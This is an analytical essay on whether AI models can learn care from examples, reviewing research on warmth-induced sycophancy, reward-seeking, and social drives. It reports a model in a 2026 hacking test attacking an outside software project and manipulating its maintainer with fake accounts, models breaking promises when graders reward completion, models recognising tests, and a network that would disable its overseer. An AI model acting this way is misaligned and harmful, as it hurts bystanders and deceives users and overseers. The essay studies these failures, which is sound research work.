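But after the researchers trained it to cheat, the model became more misaligned than one that had never read the documents. On a combined measure of harmful and deceptive conduct, where higher is worse, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without them. Chance alone would produce a separation this clear less than 1% of the time.

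The same method worked when it created a new link. Another set of documents described cheating models as judging actions mainly by their consequences. A model trained on them reasoned this way much more often after it learned to cheat, while learning to cheat without the documents had no such effect. Li and colleagues also created new links. As Jose and Stastny describe the experiments, documents connected certain cheese preferences with pro-American values, and later training in one brought out the other.

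Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one. This is plausible, but they tested only one model and one set of coding problems. They changed the model through an adapter and used fewer documents than a large company might. The two sets of documents also differed in subject and content, so something other than whether the association was new or old might explain why only one set worked.

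For care, the result would depend on what the model has already learned. Brazilek and Tidmarsh give the example of a model whose pretraining text taught it that compassion is unprofessional. Later training could teach it to answer kindly in conversations without removing that association. The kindness might then disappear when a company tells the model to act professionally. Asking the model whether professionals should be compassionate might not reveal the problem, since Jose and Stastny's model gave all the expected answers too.

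### What the more successful data had in common

Linking good conduct to the assistant's own character seems to help. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared 5,400 documents that described AI assistants as compassionate toward animals with 5,400 that praised animal welfare without mentioning AI. The first set made the model more compassionate as an assistant. In one of the fictional tests, Claude misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Its good conduct was evidently tied to the character called Claude, and that tie helps only when the model recognizes itself in the character. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

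Variety helped too, as long as it covered different situations. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to some of their safety conversations. The requests stayed the same and the tools were no use for them, but the models improved faster on tests that required tool use. Varied wording seems less important, since the animal documents repeated phrases far more than the questions and answers did but had a larger effect at first.

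It is less clear how much the form of the text matters. Documents taught Claude the contents of its constitution better than conversations did, but they had only a slight advantage on open-ended questions about its values. The small set of advice that worked so well contained only conversations. The quality of the replies in that set probably mattered more than their form, since removing the final rewriting step undid most of the improvement.

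How long the effects lasted seems to depend as much on later training as on the original examples. Good conduct lasted best when later training also rewarded it, as in Anthropic's experiments, and compassion for animals faded when later examples did not involve it. Minder and colleagues restored most of their models' weakened values by mixing some of the original examples into later training. A developer could do the same with examples of care, with little extra effort, whenever it trains the model on a new skill. The model would then behave more caringly, but we could not tell whether its care would last without those examples.

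## Do models that speak with care also act with care?

Models that speak with care don't reliably act with care. When researchers trained models to sound warmer, the models made more factual mistakes, especially with sad users. In a separate 2026 test, a leading model kept attacking a stranger's software project even in situations where it said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. Later models attacked much less, but they also suspected more often that they were in a test.

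### Warmer replies, more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, started with 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots. They rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while keeping the content, then trained five models from 2024 on the results, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. To confirm that the training had worked, they calculated how much more likely each model's replies were to follow the words "The friend said" than "The stranger said".

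They then asked the warm models and the originals questions with clear right answers. The warm models made more errors on every test: 8.6 percentage points more on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The originals' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so these are large increases. (In their summary, the researchers give a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages.)

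The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. Some expressed a feeling, and others suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

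Users' anger and happiness made no significant difference, so the warm models had trouble mainly with users who were sad or mistaken. Researchers call the tendency to agree with users' mistakes sycophancy.

Ibrahim and colleagues found little sign that the training had damaged the models generally. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model's knowledge score dropped, and they refused harmful requests about as often. The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning brief and emotionally neutral. Compared with the originals, the cold models ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. The warmth, rather than the training itself, therefore seems to have caused the warm models' mistakes.

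### Comfort without the correction

Suppose a widower writes that he has felt low since the funeral and has stopped taking his blood pressure tablets because he feels no different without them. A reply that sympathizes and agrees may please him more than one that sympathizes and tells him that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, but only the second helps him. The warm models learned to sound caring but became more likely to give the first kind of reply. This shift was largest with sad people, who may be less likely to check what they hear.

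Nobody had rewritten the training replies to contain more errors, so the models probably made more errors because they already associated warmth with agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship, and models learn from text that includes many such people. Training a model to sound like a friend may therefore make it more likely to portray the kind of friend who avoids an awkward subject. Errors also rose, though less consistently, when the researchers instructed two models to be warm instead of training them to be. This supports the explanation, because an instruction can only bring out an association that the model already has.

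But warmth doesn't have to reduce accuracy. A good nurse can be gentle with a frightened patient and still correct him. The experiment rewarded a warm style but never specifically taught the models to correct people warmly. A developer could add a few thousand examples of affectionate replies that tell a sad person he is wrong, then repeat the tests. If the extra errors disappeared, the problem would be which examples of warmth the model had read.

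The tests also measure only part of what a person needs. A lonely user might benefit from a kind reply that contains a small mistake, and a wrong trivia answer hurts almost nobody, though the medical errors are harder to excuse.

### A hacking exercise that reached real people

Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, one of its strongest models, responded to prompts about users' wellbeing about as well as earlier models did, with some decline in conversations about suicide and self-harm. These results covered only what the model said, and they gave little warning of how it would treat a stranger who got in the way of a task.

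In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

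In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose developers were not part of the exercise. It then used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes the project accepts. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

The exercise's instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's findings. The model tried permitted methods first and failed, so leaving the maintainer alone would probably have meant failing the exercise. Anthropic treated the error as a mitigating factor in how far the model overreached, but still called its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The company had never seen a model manipulate real people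 in this way, in earlier incidents or in its own tests.

### Answering one way and acting another

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it had good grounds for believing this, the incident would show a factual mistake more than a lack of concern. Such mistakes happened in four other incidents where, according to Anthropic, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

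In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. During a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary because it can only read a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a program simulated the results of its actions so that nobody was at risk. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

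With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside the exercise. But the additions didn't change how often it attacked. Even with all 16, it attacked in every trial. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 trials.

The instruction stopped most of the attacks, but the information about the maintainer did not. We would expect the information to be enough for a caring model, because knowing that someone will get hurt is a reason to stop. Mythos 5 behaved more like a model that refrains from harming people only when forbidden to.

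Nobody real was in danger in these replays, so a model that suspected it was in a simulation was right. This makes the attack rate less alarming, but it doesn't easily explain why the same model, given the same summary, gave an answer that didn't match its actions. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said that attacking would harm real people. The mismatch depends on the question, though: when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, it was clear in only three models, all versions of Claude.

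The models' private reasoning included explicit thoughts about harm in 11% to 57% of the trials in which they attacked, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the attack to continue.

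The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motive is probably finishing the task, though they can't confirm this without knowing how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. The model made more of these errors than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers also suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Kutasov and colleagues had found that practice in giving ethical advice improved Claude's actions in fictional tests, so good conduct can carry over from conversation to action, but evidently doesn't always.

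### Before and after the attack began

Some results from Anthropic's own replays are more encouraging. When Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from early points in the run, the model began the attack 83% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people, the figure fell to 13%.

That warning came before the attack. When Anthropic restarted the model partway through the attack, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of momentum, which could explain why AISI's additions had no effect, since AISI restarted the model when the malicious code was ready to send. Another difference is that AISI added facts to a summary, while Anthropic inserted a thought about harm into the model's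 reasoning.

The fall from 83% to 13% suggests that Mythos 5 can act on concern for others if the thought occurs to it early enough. It often attacked without considering harm at all, so part of its failure seems to be that it didn't notice the harm. Noticing harm is part of a caring disposition, and here Anthropic had done that part for the model.

### Newer models

To find out how common this conduct is, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and gave them to eight models. In each one, the model had already failed several times and could try to attack someone outside the exercise.

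| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
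| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Five of the eight models mostly refrained from attacking for ethical reasons or because of the rules, even though they had a task to finish. This is some of the better evidence that a model can put a stranger's interests first. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had an attack rate of 0%, so they would look equally safe on that measure alone, but GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical difficulties and might attack if attacking were easier.

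The category "harmful or outside the task" combines two motives, avoiding harm and staying within the task. A model may follow the rules of an exercise without caring about the maintainer at all. In one excerpt, Opus 5 rightly rejected an attack as "categorically out of scope and not something I will do", but didn't mention the person the attack would have hurt.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also found improvement in its replays, where newer models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. But in AISI's exercises, the newer Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to raise the possibility that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore can't tell whether the newer models have become more considerate or just better at recognizing tests.

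A model's suspicion that a scenario is fake can also make its conduct look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. If it believed that no outsider existed, its 32% attack rate is weak evidence of how it would treat a real outsider, though it still broke the rules of its task.

### How rewards for finishing can crowd out concern

If reinforcement learning rewards a model only for finishing its task, time spent on someone else's problem lowers the score. Suppose a model pauses to help a bystander in 20 of every 100 attempts. It finishes the task in half of those attempts and in three-quarters of the others, which gives 10 successes with a pause and 60 without. If each round of training made the model imitate only its successful attempts, the share of attempts with a pause would fall from 20% to 14% after one round, 10% after two and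 7% after three, even without any explicit penalty for helping.

A model may also learn to pay attention to the grader, the automated process that scores its work. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn a high reward and does it, from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. The boat that circled a harbour for bonus points was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of reward. A model is seeking reward without hacking it if it considers cheating but refrains because a grader might catch it.

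Reward-seeking is hard to detect from good behavior alone, because a model that tries to help people and a model that tries to get a high score will both be kind if the grader rewards kindness. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two motives by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents that described the grader as having opposite preferences, one for each copy. Any difference in how the copies then behave shows how much the model's conduct depends on what it believes the grader prefers.

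They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two versions.

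Anyone who tested only the copy with the 9% rate might have concluded that o3 usually keeps its promises. A model could show the same kind of conditional concern for people, comforting a user when it expects a grader to approve and ignoring the user when it expects the grader to count only finished tasks. More training might not fix this, because if developers penalize the model for ignoring someone, it may learn only that graders check for neglect in that kind of situation.

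These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the results don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The effect also may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in so many ways that we can't tell which difference mattered.

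Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make models more likely to discover and rely on reward-seeking, because working out what the grader wants is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. If training includes ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind will earn a reward in about a tenth of the training, but working out what the grader wants can help with all ten. Varied training is usually a good way to teach a model something general, but here it could teach the model to seek reward.

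### Rewarding good conduct directly

The same pressures could make care more common if caring attempts scored higher across many kinds of task. OpenAI tried something similar by using reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic scenarios. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with openly available models. After only 100 steps of training, GPT-OSS-20B showed more of these traits in subjects its training had not covered. It also did better on separate alignment tests and became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character.

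The effect was much weaker in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic training data was not good enough to improve those models and that newer models had less room to improve. The traits they name are only loosely related to care. A truthful model would have given the widower better information about his tablets, but it might not have asked how he was coping.

A grader would still have to judge what counts as caring, so researchers would need to repeat the training and then change what the model believes about the grader, as Højmark's team did.

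### What a fair test needs

In a fair test of whether a model acts with care, caring requires a real sacrifice, the recipient is unfamiliar, and nothing suggests that it is a test. AISI's exercise met the first condition, because sparing the maintainer probably meant failing the task. It partly met the second, because the maintainer was a stranger who appeared in the middle of technical work, although models' training data includes a good deal about attacks on software projects. But like Anthropic's fictional tests, it measured only whether a model would refrain from harm, not whether it would go out of its way to help.

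Suppose a model plans deliveries for a spare-parts company and is rewarded for how many parcels go out each hour. One parcel would require a long detour. According to a note in the customer's file, the part is for a stairlift, and his wife has been sleeping in an armchair since it broke. Nobody has asked the model to read the notes or think about customers' lives. It can schedule the detour, ask a manager for permission or leave the parcel until next week.

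Testers would compare this with an identical case in which the part is for a showroom display. If the model made the detour 70% of the time for the couple and 65% for the showroom, the wife's situation would have had little effect on its choice. Testers could also lengthen the detour step by step. They could also run the test on two copies of the model, one trained to believe that graders reward kindness and the other that graders reward speed. If the model has a caring disposition, both copies should help the couple.

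Hiding the test from the model is the hardest part. Testers can search a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and ask it afterwards what it thought was going on, but the two methods can give different results. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of its runs, but when asked about the exercise's purpose, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Some models recognize even a disguised test of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's wishes and the user's as a trap and sided with the user.

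A test with a real person would be the most convincing, but the incident in July shows why testers can't responsibly run one. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Anthropic, AISI has committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. Records of ordinary use would at least partly avoid the problem of suspicion. But they probably contain few cases in which the model has to give up its task to help a stranger, and researchers could not set up a matching case without the stranger for comparison.

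## Are examples enough, or does care need a motive of its own?

Examples of care are probably enough to teach a language model what caring people do, and to make it act like them much of the time. They are less likely to make it put concern for others ahead of whatever it is rewarded for, unless part of its training also depends on what happens to the people it affects. Researchers who think care needs a motive of its own mostly argue from human biology, and their case is stronger for AI that learns from reward than for AI that learns by predicting text.

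### Drives that come before examples

Steven Byrnes studies how to make AI safe if developers build it on the same principles as the brain. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he describes a reward function built into the brain that makes eating feel good when we are hungry and pain feel bad. He thinks this function also includes social rewards, two of which matter most for kindness. According to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Sympathy Reward makes us feel good when a friend feels good and bad when a friend suffers. Approval Reward does the same when the friend is thinking about us. It also extends to imagined observers, which is why people can take pride in keeping a promise nobody else knows about.

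In this account, examples show a child how to help, but the wish to help comes from the drives. Byrnes illustrates this in *Foom & Doom 2* with Ahmed, who is queueing for ice cream. An onlooker with no social drives learns what Ahmed wants and how queueing gets it for him, but has no reason to be glad for him, or to join the queue unless they already like ice cream. Someone could also watch a nurse calm a frightened patient and learn only how to calm people, a skill that a swindler could use too. Even copying needs a motive. We are more likely to try skateboarding if someone we admire takes it up, and less likely if someone we despise does.

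This is why Byrnes argues in *Two paths forward* that raising an AI in a loving family would not be enough to make it safe. His view gets some support from the mice that learned to rescue pups by watching a mother, because their brains already had a network for parenting. But his two social rewards are still hypotheses, and he acknowledges that nobody has fully worked out how they operate. Even if he is right about people, another kind of learner might learn to care in a different way.

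### Kindness with different motives

Drives matter because different motives can lead to the same caring act. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to want her to notice it following the rules, rather than to value the rules themselves as she might hope. That motive would give it no reason to follow them when she is away.

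Human ratings can't easily separate lasting kindness from kindness that would stop if there were something to gain. Suppose that of every 100 replies a pretrained model might give, 60 come from lasting kindness, 5 come from the conditional kind, and 35 are rude or incoherent. If raters eliminate the 35, every remaining reply is kind, but the ratio of lasting to conditional kindness is still 12 to 1. Byrnes makes this argument in *Foom & Doom 2* without the numbers. He thinks the starting ratio is good, because kind people in ordinary text seldom betray anyone. He worries that reinforcement learning on difficult tasks will make it worse by rewarding success however the model achieves it.

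This prediction fits the versions of o3 that increasingly broke promises when they expected the grader to favor finished tasks. But developers can change the ratio. If raters also judged cases in which kindness required a sacrifice, they would see some of the conditional kindness fail and could train against it.

### Preferences that only resemble ours

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that training on human text would give an AI human preferences in any form we would want. In a supplement to the book, *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, they compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but people came to care about things that usually went along with this, such as sex, and hardly at all about the genes. An AI trained to love people might likewise care about something that only accompanied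 love in training. They expect its preferences to relate to ours in a "tangential, strange, and complicated way". It might, for example, keep people alive against their will or preserve them like insects in amber. They also reject the hope that an AI raised with love would behave well.

They argue partly from children's care for their parents, which is rare among animals. They trace it in humans to conditions such as long childhoods and grandparents who help raise the young, none of which is likely to apply to AI. Hinton's proposal casts AI as the mother, and nearly all mammals and birds care for their young, but evolution produced that kind of care too, so their objection still applies.

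The comparison with evolution is weaker where examples are concerned, because natural selection could only favour animals that left more descendants, not show them what wanting descendants would be like. Pretraining corrects a model on a vast number of sentences in which people explain what they want for each other and why, so it leaves less room for the model to learn a strange substitute for care. The model could still learn a substitute such as agreement, which often accompanies care but is not the same thing. When researchers trained models to be warm, the models also became more likely to agree with sad users' mistakes.

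Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, that humane behaviour in training is little evidence of what a much smarter AI would do with far more options. No test of today's models can refute this, because none can give them those options. The argument is a good reason not to extrapolate far from test results, but it doesn't show that current models have alien preferences.

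### What a predictor of human text starts with

Byrnes points out that during pretraining, observing that the next letter is "a" directly makes a language model more likely to produce "a" in that context. A model that reads kind words therefore becomes more likely to write them, without needing a wish to imitate. Nothing like this happens in a brain, where hearing a word and saying it are separate processes, so a person needs a reason to repeat the kind words they hear.

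Byrnes therefore applies his argument about drives differently to today's language models. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), which is about artificial superintelligence, he writes that systems trained by imitation aren't ruthless by default, because the people they imitate aren't.

To write a convincing caring parent, a model has to capture much of what such a parent notices and does. A user can bring this out with one sentence telling the model to love and protect people as a parent would. On this view, training only has to select the caring persona and keep it in place, rather than create care.

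Byrnes offers rough numbers for how much of a model's ability comes from pretraining. He guesses that a model might produce a difficult proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after post-training. The probability would then have doubled about 164 times, with about 156 of those doublings in pretraining. If care is similar, post-training mostly chooses between patterns the model already has.

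That choice can still change the model's character completely. If a caring persona starts with a 90% share, halving the odds in its favour eight times reduces that share to about 3%. So a small amount of later training could determine whether a model cares, even if pretraining supplied nearly everything it knows about care.

Viteri argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and procedure matter more than the hardware and learning algorithm. An obvious objection is that a program that searches a loving family's house for a chess set and then plays against itself for ten years won't have anything like a human childhood. A language model is far more open to what people say, but the example shows that surroundings affect a learner only in ways its design allows.

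People disagree about whether a model's human-like kindness will last as it becomes more capable. Byrnes, asked roughly this question, answers "Beats me". In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a reader suggests that a system trained to imitate people could learn to pursue long-term goals while keeping human-like goals, since people make long-term plans without becoming ruthless. Byrnes replies that a system that keeps learning long enough must select new ideas by their results, which would gradually dilute what it learned from people. Researchers can partly test this by measuring a model's concern for bystanders at several points during reinforcement learning, as they did with o3's promises.

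### Building in a parent's drive

If care needs its own motive, developers could try to recreate the one that parents have. In one proposal, researchers would first train a simulated "mother" agent to survive. They would then place a weaker "baby" agent beside it and reward the mother only for how long the baby lives. If the mother found inventive ways to protect the baby in unfamiliar surroundings, researchers would look for the mechanism behind this behavior and rebuild it to protect people instead.

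Giving an AI model its own motive to care is attractive because animal parents adapt their care well to new conditions. A stray cat can raise kittens in a city that is nothing like the places where cats evolved. But nobody has a detailed design for such a motive, and a mother rewarded only for her baby's survival might learn to lock it in a box.

Byrnes would instead write something like the human social rewards into an AI's reward function, leaving out the ones that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights. He lists many ways this could go wrong. Sympathy Reward alone might lead a powerful AI to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, because that reward favours pleasure over the lives people want to lead. An AI that wanted approval might brainwash people into admiring it. An AI might also sympathise with teddy bears, or fail to sympathise with people. A built-in motive could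 therefore fail as badly as a learned one, and Byrnes says that nobody yet knows how to write the code for it.

Real mothers are an uncertain model for AI too. A mother who would die for her son may do much less for a neighbour's child, and animals often abandon their young when food is scarce. Some parents neglect or abuse their children, and even devoted parents lose patience when they are tired. An AI need not get tired, so it could avoid some of these failures.

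Control is a more serious problem. Parents make decisions for a baby because it can't, and good parents do so less as the child grows up. In Hinton's proposal, people would never catch up with the AI, so it might never stop deciding for them. Parents also shape what their children come to want. An AI that did this could make people easier to satisfy without making them better off. These are good reasons not to copy every part of maternal instinct, but they aren't reasons to reject an AI that acts for people's good, which includes leaving them room to run their own lives.

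### Learning by trying things

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist and philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, focuses more on how children learn than on which drives they have. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, recorded in October 2025, she describes a video of her young son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He bangs it and turns it over, mostly without getting anything to eat. She regards this as experimenting, in which children change something, see what happens and work out what causes what.

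Wladawsky-Berger (2023) describes how her team compared four-year-olds with AI models on problems of this kind. The children saw on-screen machines that lit up for only some combinations of blocks. The models tested are now several generations old, and today's agents can run their own experiments, so the comparison is better evidence about children than about current AI.

Experimenting matters for care because people differ in what helps them. A girl whose little brother is crying might offer him her favourite toy, see him push it away, and try a hug. She learns that what comforts her doesn't always comfort him. A model can read thousands of such scenes, but in pretraining it never gets to try something and see how the other person reacts. When agents do learn from the results of their actions, the task is often to pass software tests and seldom to comfort someone.

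Gopnik calls AI a cultural technology, more like a library than an intelligent being. The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) presents this view through stories, including those of the golem and stone soup. The John Templeton Foundation reports that Gopnik thinks the golem, a clay creature that escapes its maker's control, is the wrong story for current AI. In the stone soup story, travellers boil a stone and persuade villagers to add everything that makes the soup worth eating. By analogy, any care in a model's replies came from the people who wrote its training text.

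That view seems right about where the care comes from, but it fits less well with what models now do. Unlike a library, a model can act, for example by creating fake accounts to put pressure on a stranger. Once a system acts, we need to know whose good its actions serve, regardless of who wrote the examples it learned from.

### A learner that ignores the result for others

Balogh puts the argument that care needs its own source into mathematical form. Imagine two versions of the simulated world in which Anna may ask the child network for water. In one version, going without water harms her. In the other, the labels are the opposite way round, so that getting water counts as harm. The actions, their physical results and the network's rewards for its own task are identical. The network learns to maximize

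J(θ) = E[Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t)]

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and r is the reward it gets for its own task when it takes action a_t in situation s_t. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over possible outcomes.

The harm to Anna appears nowhere in the formula or in the network's inputs. Every training step is therefore the same in both worlds, and so is the finished network. When Balogh reversed all the labels in the simulation, the results matched to the last bit. The network could observe that someone was thirsty, but nothing in its objective made this matter. In a later test, a network without the added parts described below missed 0.354 requests per step.

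The proof takes one line, and the result is close to true by definition. It is still useful because it shows the need to add at least one source of training that varies with what happens to the other person. Balogh calls such a source a witness.

### A glass of water

Balogh then adds three parts to the network. They are easiest to follow with the example of the child who would rather keep playing a video game than fetch a glass of water.

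A fixed vocabulary of harm gives each immediate result a score that the child can't change. Relieving someone's thirst scores 1, and so does anything else that harms nobody. Letting the deadline pass scores 0.2, and giving anyone poisoned water scores 0.

A learned measure of acceptability then takes the future into account:

g(s, a) = min{ℓ(s, a), min_s′ max_b g(s′, b)}

Here ℓ is the immediate score, s′ is a situation that could follow, and b is an action the child could take next. The measure assumes the worst situation that could follow and the best response to it. If the water is clean and one step is left, playing on scores 0.2 because the request will expire. With two steps left, it scores 1 because the child can finish a turn and still bring the water. If the water is poisoned, that same turn scores only 0.2 because by the next step the child could only hand over poison or let the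 deadline pass.

Finally, a veto removes every action that scores below 0.5, so the game can't outweigh the request, however exciting it becomes. If no action reaches 0.5, the child must take the one with the highest score. Otherwise, it chooses the remaining action it likes best.

How the mother teaches also matters. If she brings the water whenever the child doesn't, and the child still keeps its points and gets the thanks, the child does best by continuing to play. It learns to help when neglecting someone ends its turn without any reward. Balogh's network also didn't need a demonstration of every kind of help. Nobody showed it how to replace poisoned water, but it discovered how in every run. Examples were less important here than a signal that depended on what happened to the other person.

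### The results and their limits

Balogh also tested the method in a second simulated world, where someone asks for a reply within two steps. The network can draft a reply privately, change it or say it aloud, and one word is harmful if spoken. To stress-test the check that rejects damaging updates, Balogh used further training that made the network's internal representations of the harmful and harmless words more alike. The protected networks still completed all 270 speech episodes without saying the harmful word.

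These were among the 486 episodes without avoidable harm, which came from testing three networks in each of 162 starting situations. None of them lasted longer than two actions. The table shows the results for the 162 situations when the network's own task was worth 60 points per step.

| What limited the network's actions | Episodes with avoidable harm | Average reward for the network |
|---|---|---|
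| Nothing | 144 | 68.67 |
| A veto based only on immediate harm | 18 | 35.52 |
| The learned veto, which looks ahead | 0 | 22.73 |

Under the learned veto, the network gave up about two-thirds of the reward it could otherwise have earned, so it did help others at the expense of its own goals. But Balogh supplied much of what a carer normally has to work out, including which results are harmful, what each action leads to and which role each person has. The guarantee also failed after small additions to the world, because the old measure allowed some harmful actions when two people could ask for water at once or the water could run out. An earlier version, whose measure covered only immediate effects, failed its preregistered test, partly because one of five networks kept putting off help until it could no longer help safely.

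The veto doesn't protect the mother either. If the reward for helping fell below about 82% of the reward for the network's own task, the network did better by switching her off. Balogh also has no general result showing that the child would keep its veto if it could remove it. Hinton raised a similar doubt about systems that can change their own code.

The construction gives care priority without giving the network a wish to help. The child would still prefer the game. The network acts for someone's good even when this means giving something up, which meets one part of the definition of a caring disposition. But it doesn't have to notice the need, because its inputs already describe who needs what.

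### Does human writing count as a witness?

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a model that learns from human text, because what people write depends on what happens to others. If water hurt thirsty people, novels would show mothers keeping it away from their children, and a model trained on those novels would learn something different. Balogh doesn't claim that care can't arise from richer training, or that a language model's knowledge of care has no effect.

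Caring for someone requires tracking what happens to them, but tracking isn't enough, because a torturer also closely tracks what happens to the victim. Pretraining teaches a model to predict both torturers and nurses, so something else has to determine which one it acts like.

Later training can come much closer to the theorem's conditions. Suppose reinforcement learning scores a model only on whether it finishes a task, regardless of what happens to a bystander. Training the same starting model will then make the same changes whether the bystander is helped or hurt. The model may keep any concern it learned from text, but the score doesn't reward it for doing so.

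Ratings are weak evidence because raters seldom learn what happened to the person. Balogh tested a similar weakness by giving networks an action that hid neglect. A network that learned from reports caused harm at a rate of 0.264 per step, about 22 times the unavoidable level, while the reported harm was zero. A network that learned from people's actual condition caused only the unavoidable harm, even though nobody had told it not to hide anything. One advantage of existing human writing over ratings is that a model can't alter what people wrote before the model existed.

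Claude Mythos 5 could often say that its attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway. It had something like Balogh's vocabulary of harm, but recognizing harm didn't reliably stop it. Examples may teach a model what counts as harm more easily than they teach it to put avoiding harm first.

### How far a model is like a child

Language models lack the inborn drives that children have, but this difference may matter less than it seems. A child has to develop adult kindness from drives and experience, while a model starts from the writing of millions of adults who have already developed it. The model can therefore reproduce kind behavior without the drives that helped produce it in people, though it may not respond as those adults would in situations they never wrote about.

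Children also differ from models in that they choose whom to copy. A child who admires her grandmother may copy her and ignore a rude uncle. A pretrained model copies whoever is likely to be speaking in a given text, so developers have to choose for it.

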